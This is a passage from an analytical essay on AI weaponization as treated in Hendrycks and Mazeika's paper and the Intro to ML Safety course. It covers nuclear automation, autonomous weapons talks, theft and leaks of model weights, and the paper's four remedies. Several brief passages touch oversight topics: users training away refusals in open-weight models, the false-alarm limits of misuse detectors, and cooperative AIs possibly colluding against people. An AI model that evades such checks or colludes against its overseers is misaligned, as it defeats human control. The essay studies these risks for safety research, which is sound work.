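The discussion did happen, but the example leaves out that a senior officer rejected the idea. The idea also wasn't entirely new. In the 1980s the Soviet Union built Perimeter, a partly automatic system for retaliating if an attack killed the country's leaders, though it seems to have left the final step to officers in a bunker.

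Governments have since moved the other way, at least in their public statements. In 2022 the United States, Britain and France pledged to keep humans in control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. In November 2024 President Biden and President Xi agreed that people, rather than AI, should make that decision. Russia joined neither statement. Other countries have no obvious way to check such a promise, because it concerns software and procedures that every nuclear power keeps secret.

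A government could honor a promise to keep a human in the process and still put AI into the systems that detect an attack and advise the leader. If a machine reports incoming missiles and recommends a response, a person with a few minutes to decide may do little more than approve it. In the false alarm of 1983, Stanislav Petrov had reasons to distrust the report and was willing to act on them, but the promise doesn't ensure that the next person will have such reasons or be willing to act on them.

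### Autonomous weapons

The last example is that the superpowers "have declined to sign agreements banning autonomous weapons". This is misleading, because there was no such treaty to sign. Countries had been discussing these weapons since 2014 under a UN convention on conventional arms, and the United States and Russia opposed negotiations on a binding ban. China said in 2018 that it supported a ban on using fully autonomous weapons but not on developing them, and it defined such weapons so narrowly that few real ones would qualify.

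None of the five examples concerns weapons used in an actual war. Hendrycks and Mazeika could instead have cited Libya, where a UN panel reported in 2021 that forces had used drones programmed to attack without a connection to an operator. The panel did not establish that any of these drones had killed someone while acting on its own.

The talks have continued without producing a treaty. The UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, asked for one by 2026, and the expert group working on a text had to report to a review conference that year. The group decides by consensus, so a single country can block it. In November 2025 more than 150 countries supported a resolution on the subject in a committee of the UN General Assembly, but the United States and Russia voted against it. The paper's claim therefore holds up better in substance than in wording. Route 1 would also lead countries to refuse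 to negotiate, since each power expects its rivals to build the weapons anyway. But a refusal doesn't prove that this is the cause, because a government might refuse for other reasons, such as believing that existing law is enough.

### Can a powerful AI be copied and pasted?

Route 3 also relies on powerful AI being easier to copy than earlier weapons. This difference is clearest with nuclear weapons, which need rare materials and large factories, and smaller with biological weapons, since germs reproduce on their own.

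The file is easy to move. An AI model consists mainly of its weights, the numbers it learned in training. A trillion weights stored at two bytes each take up two terabytes. A connection of one gigabit per second could transfer that in under five hours. Running the model is harder, because holding the weights in memory would take 25 specialized chips with 80 gigabytes each, or about seven if the thief compressed the weights to a quarter of their size. Most individuals could not get that much hardware without renting it, but a criminal group or a small state could.

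Thefts and leaks of AI models have already happened. In October 2022, a month after the paper's last revision, hackers broke into the company NovelAI, and its image-generating model spread online. In early 2023 Meta shared its language model LLaMA with approved researchers, and within about a week somebody had posted it on a public forum. Neither model was much use as a weapon, but the cases show that a developer can do little once a copy is out.

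Theft may not be necessary, because many companies publish their models' weights for anyone to download. Users can then run the model without supervision and train away its refusals. In *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (October 2026), Epoch AI estimated how far these models trail the best closed ones in cybersecurity. If that gap applied to Mythos Preview, models with similar hacking ability would have become freely available in October or November 2026. But Epoch AI had judged Mythos to be seven months ahead of the trend in exploiting flaws, so open models that followed the older trend would not match it until about the middle of 2027. On either estimate, keeping a dangerous model private gives defenders months rather than years to repair their software.

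## What did the paper and the course propose to do about weaponization, and how was it taught?

Appendix B of "X-Risk Analysis for AI Research" describes twelve research problems and matches them to the eight hazards. Hendrycks and Mazeika recommend four of the twelve against weaponization: machine learning for cyberdefense, machine learning to help leaders make better decisions (which they call "improving epistemics"), cooperative AI, and anomaly detection. They admit that none of these will "decisively solve the problem", but they expect them to make weaponization less likely and less severe. They add that policy could also help but is outside the paper's scope.

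Because the four areas exclude policy, they leave out a lot, such as treaties on autonomous weapons and laws on who may use a dangerous model. The choice makes sense in a guide for machine learning researchers, who can build a malware detector but can't negotiate a treaty. However, the four areas cover only what one profession could contribute, which may not be what would help most.

### Cyberdefense

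"X-Risk Analysis for AI Research" argues that using machine learning to make computers harder to break into would reduce the need for AI weapons. Cyberattacks would succeed less often and become less attractive, and fewer attacks would mean fewer crises between states.

This is plausible if the defenses spread to everyone. If only one country has them, it might attack more freely, because it has less to fear from retaliation.

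Elsewhere in the appendix, though not under weaponization, Hendrycks and Mazeika give a more direct reason for better security, which is that it would make strong AI harder to steal. This would help against the lone attacker of Route 3 regardless of how anyone's incentives change. It would not stop attackers who use models that companies publish or who can build their own.

They also restrict the area to work that is "clearly defensive and not easily repurposed into offensive techniques". This includes threat detectors but excludes automated penetration testers, which break into a system to find its weak points, because they would also work on somebody else's system.

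The rule is hard to follow in practice. According to the course's *Schedule*, the cyberdefense lecture covers intrusion detection and malicious programs, which fit the rule easily, but also automated patching and fuzzing. Attackers also use fuzzing, which means feeding a program large numbers of strange inputs to make it fail, and patching depends on somebody finding the flaw first. In the *Pragmatic AI Safety* essay on the same research areas, Hendrycks lists the criticism that funders would have to strongly discourage work on attack capabilities for the area to do any good. The same difficulty arose when Anthropic withheld Claude Mythos Preview because of its hacking ability, which also made the model useful to the defenders who received it.

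### Better decisions by leaders

Political leaders in a crisis often have to decide quickly, with little foresight and strong emotions. Hendrycks and Mazeika cite the Cuban Missile Crisis as a case where such conditions nearly led to catastrophe. They imagine AI systems that forecast world events better than any human, suggest considerations a leader has missed, and point out inconsistencies in the leader's thinking. Fewer rash decisions should lead to fewer conflicts and less demand for weapons.

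This would help against mistakes. In a false alarm (Route 2), a leader who learns that the warning is probably wrong might wait, if the armed forces haven't already automated the response. But an arms race (Route 1) can happen without anyone making a mistake. The military leader in the 2023 overview's example knows the odds and arms anyway. An accurate forecast that a rival is about to arm could even make the race worse.

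The paper calls this area "tentative" because of capabilities externalities, its term for safety research that also makes AI more capable in general. Forecasting research is an obvious candidate for this, since prediction is a large part of intelligence. The *Pragmatic AI Safety* essay lists two more objections, without necessarily endorsing them. One is the writer Nassim Taleb's argument that relying on forecasts gives people a false sense of security and leaves them more exposed to rare disasters. The other is that testing how well a system predicts rare disasters would require decades of historical data. This second problem seems serious for weaponization, because nuclear crises are so rare that a system could have an excellent record of predicting elections and still be untested on nuclear crises.

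### Cooperative AI

Cooperative AI is research on systems that are good at cooperating with people and with one another. Hendrycks and Mazeika claim only that it "could partially help rein in weaponized AIs". The idea is that a group of cooperating systems can restrain a dangerous one as long as the group is more powerful. Hendrycks explains this more fully for AI that seeks power. Being smarter than every other system would not be enough to overpower all of them, just as the person with the highest IQ does not rule the world.

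The argument is weaker for weapons because someone releasing a pathogen only has to act before anyone stops them, while someone trying to take over the world has to beat everyone else.

Cooperative AI might do more about arms races, because the paper also proposes using it to help people and machines escape "poor equilibria", bad situations that nobody can improve by acting alone. The games in the course's lecture on cooperative AI include the stag hunt, in which two hunters do best if they catch a stag together. Either can catch a hare alone, but a hunter who waits for the stag alone gets nothing.

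Suppose that mutual restraint is worth 4 to each of two countries, that arming is worth 3 whatever the rival does, and that holding back while the rival arms is worth 0. If a country thinks its rival will hold back with probability q, restraint is worth 4q on average. It beats arming only if

4q > 3, or q > 0.75

So a country that is 60% sure its rival will hold back will arm, and one that is 90% sure will not. Anything that raises trust past the threshold, such as a reliable way to check what the other side is building, could end the race. But if a country gains more by arming even when its rival is certain to hold back, trust doesn't help. The countries would then need an agreement with penalties, which is again a matter of policy.

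Critics also worry that AI systems that cooperate well might collude against people. Hendrycks suggests training general dispositions, such as a willingness to help strangers, that are of little use to a secretive group.

### Anomaly detection

Anomaly detection could help against weaponization by flagging people who are using an advanced AI system for weapons research, or by detecting unusual activity at weapons facilities and suspicious shipments of components. Monitoring facilities and shipments would work better against a chemical weapon that an AI helped to design than against an AI weapon that is mostly software, which nobody has to ship. Hendrycks and Mazeika also want detectors to scan hospitals continually for new biological hazards. This would give doctors more time to respond to an attack, though it would not prevent one.

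Misuse is hard to catch because it is rare. The course taught a measure called FPR95, the share of normal cases that a detector wrongly flags when it is set to catch 95% of the anomalies. If a detector has an FPR95 of 1%, and one request in a million is from somebody trying to make a weapon, then out of a million requests it would flag about 10,000 harmless ones and, on average, 0.95 dangerous ones. Human reviewers would have to read more than 10,000 false alarms for each real one, and they might well start ignoring alarms, which is the "alarm fatigue" that the paper warns about. Getting down to about one false alarm per real case would require a false positive rate of around one in a million.

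A detector also works only where somebody runs it, and a thief or anyone who has downloaded a published model can leave it out. The essay lists another objection, that better detection makes totalitarianism more feasible. Permanent tyranny is one way weaponized AI could do permanent damage, so better detection might reduce one existential risk while increasing another.

### How the paper rates the four areas

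Hendrycks and Mazeika rate each research problem from one to three dots on importance, neglectedness and tractability. Importance is how much risk would fall if researchers made substantial progress. Neglectedness is how little work the problem gets, and tractability is how much progress more resources would probably bring.

| Research area | Importance | Neglectedness | Tractability |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
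| Cyberdefense | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Improving epistemics | 2 | 3 | 2 |
| Cooperative AI | 3 | 3 | 1 |
| Anomaly detection | 3 | 2 | 2 |

Hendrycks briefly explains these scores in the essay. Cyberdefense gets only two for importance because reckless actors might develop powerful AI themselves instead of stealing it. It is the only one of the twelve problems with a three for tractability, because it applies existing machine learning and doesn't necessarily need new fundamental research. Better epistemics could be useful but "would not solve any fundamental problems in AI safety on its own". Cooperative AI scores lowest on tractability because experiments with several agents making sequences of decisions were especially difficult in 2022. Anomaly detection already had many researchers, but its most cited paper had only a little over 1,000 citations. One paper on adversarial robustness (resistance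 to inputs designed to fool a model) had more than 10,000.

The importance scores are for existential risk from AI as a whole, so we can't use them to tell which area would do most about weaponization. Anomaly detection scores three because it is relevant to many hazards, including deception and faulty objectives.

Hendrycks and Mazeika don't combine the scores, but people often multiply these three factors. Doing so gives cyberdefense 18, epistemics and anomaly detection 12 each, and cooperative AI 9. Cyberdefense would then tie for first among all twelve problems, despite its lower importance rating. The exact products mean little because the dots aren't measurements, and the paper describes the ratings as rough estimates that will probably change. Still, a researcher worried about weapons who took the ratings at face value would probably start with cyberdefense.

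The remedies for weaponization do not include power aversion, which means training AI to avoid gaining more power than it needs, even though it scores three for both importance and neglectedness. The essay's criticisms suggest a reason: "What military wants this functionality, unless there is international coordination?" The same question applies to any safety feature that makes a weapon less effective.

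### How the course taught weaponization

Hendrycks worked on Intro to ML Safety for eight months before its public launch in 2022. According to *Announcing the Introduction to ML Safety course*, most existing teaching material assumed readers were unusually open to the idea of existential risk from AI. The course was for people who already knew machine learning, and its makers didn't want to assume they were persuaded of the risk. Students in the ML Safety Scholars summer program tried it first.

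The order of the lectures suits that audience, because a skeptic could learn how to detect intruders on a network without first having to believe that AI might end civilization. After some background and an introduction to hazard analysis, the course covers robustness, monitoring, alignment and systemic safety, and then existential risk in detail. On the *Schedule*, anomaly detection is lecture 8, and decision-making, cyberdefense and cooperative AI are lectures 16 to 18. Weaponization is the first of six topics in lecture 20, "Possible Existential Hazards". The course therefore teaches the remedies before the problem, although the opening lecture briefly previews the hazards.

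The course also spent far more time on the remedies than on weaponization itself. In *AI Safety*, an eight-and-a-half-hour video of the course, Hendrycks covers "Possible Existential Hazards" in just under eight minutes. If he divided that time equally among the six topics on the schedule, weaponization got about 80 seconds. The lectures on the four remedies total about 109 minutes, including 43 on anomaly detection and 20 on cyberdefense. Anomaly detection is the only one of the four with a coding assignment.

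The announcement says that the hazards lecture errs on the side of including more failure modes, and refers students to "X-Risk Analysis for AI Research" for a fuller description. The paper's description of weaponization is only two paragraphs long and includes the mistaken claim about AlphaFold.

In *Surveying Safety Research Directions*, a talk at a research workshop in February 2023, Hendrycks (2023) mentioned bad actors who could repurpose AI to make bioweapons, an example missing from the paper's entry. He also said that weaponized AI "in combination with other things can get very existential". This is close to treating weaponization as a risk factor, and is more careful than the passage in Appendix B that calls it an existential risk outright.

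The readings improved for one later cohort, which was assigned the 2023 overview of catastrophic risks in the week on systemic safety. Students therefore read about engineered pandemics and automated warfare in the same week as the lectures on cyberdefense and cooperative AI. "X-Risk Analysis for AI Research" was optional reading the week after, when students reached the hazards lecture and the assigned reading was about natural selection among AI systems.

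### A student's criticism

Soon after the launch, an oil and gas engineer reviewed the course on the forum LessWrong in *My Thoughts on the ML Safety Course*. The engineer had experience of industrial safety but had not worked in machine learning. The reviewer liked the systematic approach but thought the chapter on existential risk relied on the opinions of famous people and "surface level arguments". The reviewer also thought it lacked concrete threat models, meaning step-by-step accounts of how today's systems could lead to disaster. Weaponized AI was the most concrete example the reviewer could find in the course.

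The reviewer also couldn't see what some of the remedies had to do with ML safety, and asked whether the field was supposed to protect humanity from misaligned AI or to stop bad actors from hijacking AI. Thomas Woodside, who helped create the course and later co-wrote the 2023 overview, replied that the two are connected, because a thief could steal a model from a responsible developer and use it irresponsibly. The reviewer's question is still understandable, because the course explains weaponization three lectures after cyberdefense and leaves students to work out the connection themselves.

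On the missing threat models, Woodside replied that the section was incomplete and should be finished by the end of the fall. A commenter defended the brevity, arguing that some students wanted only the technical content and that too much about existential risk might put them off. The reviewer answered that it might then be better to drop the chapter than to show quotations without engaging with the arguments. Someone replied that Hendrycks apparently planned to add more arguments soon.

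This criticism is more serious because the course's final assignment, according to the announcement, encourages students to evaluate the arguments about AI safety for themselves. That is a good exercise for an audience that may not be persuaded, but a list of eminent people who are worried gives students little to evaluate except how far to trust those people. To judge weaponization, students would need to know the steps by which a weapon could lead to a permanent catastrophe. The 2023 overview explained more of those steps than either the 2022 paper or the eight-minute lecture.
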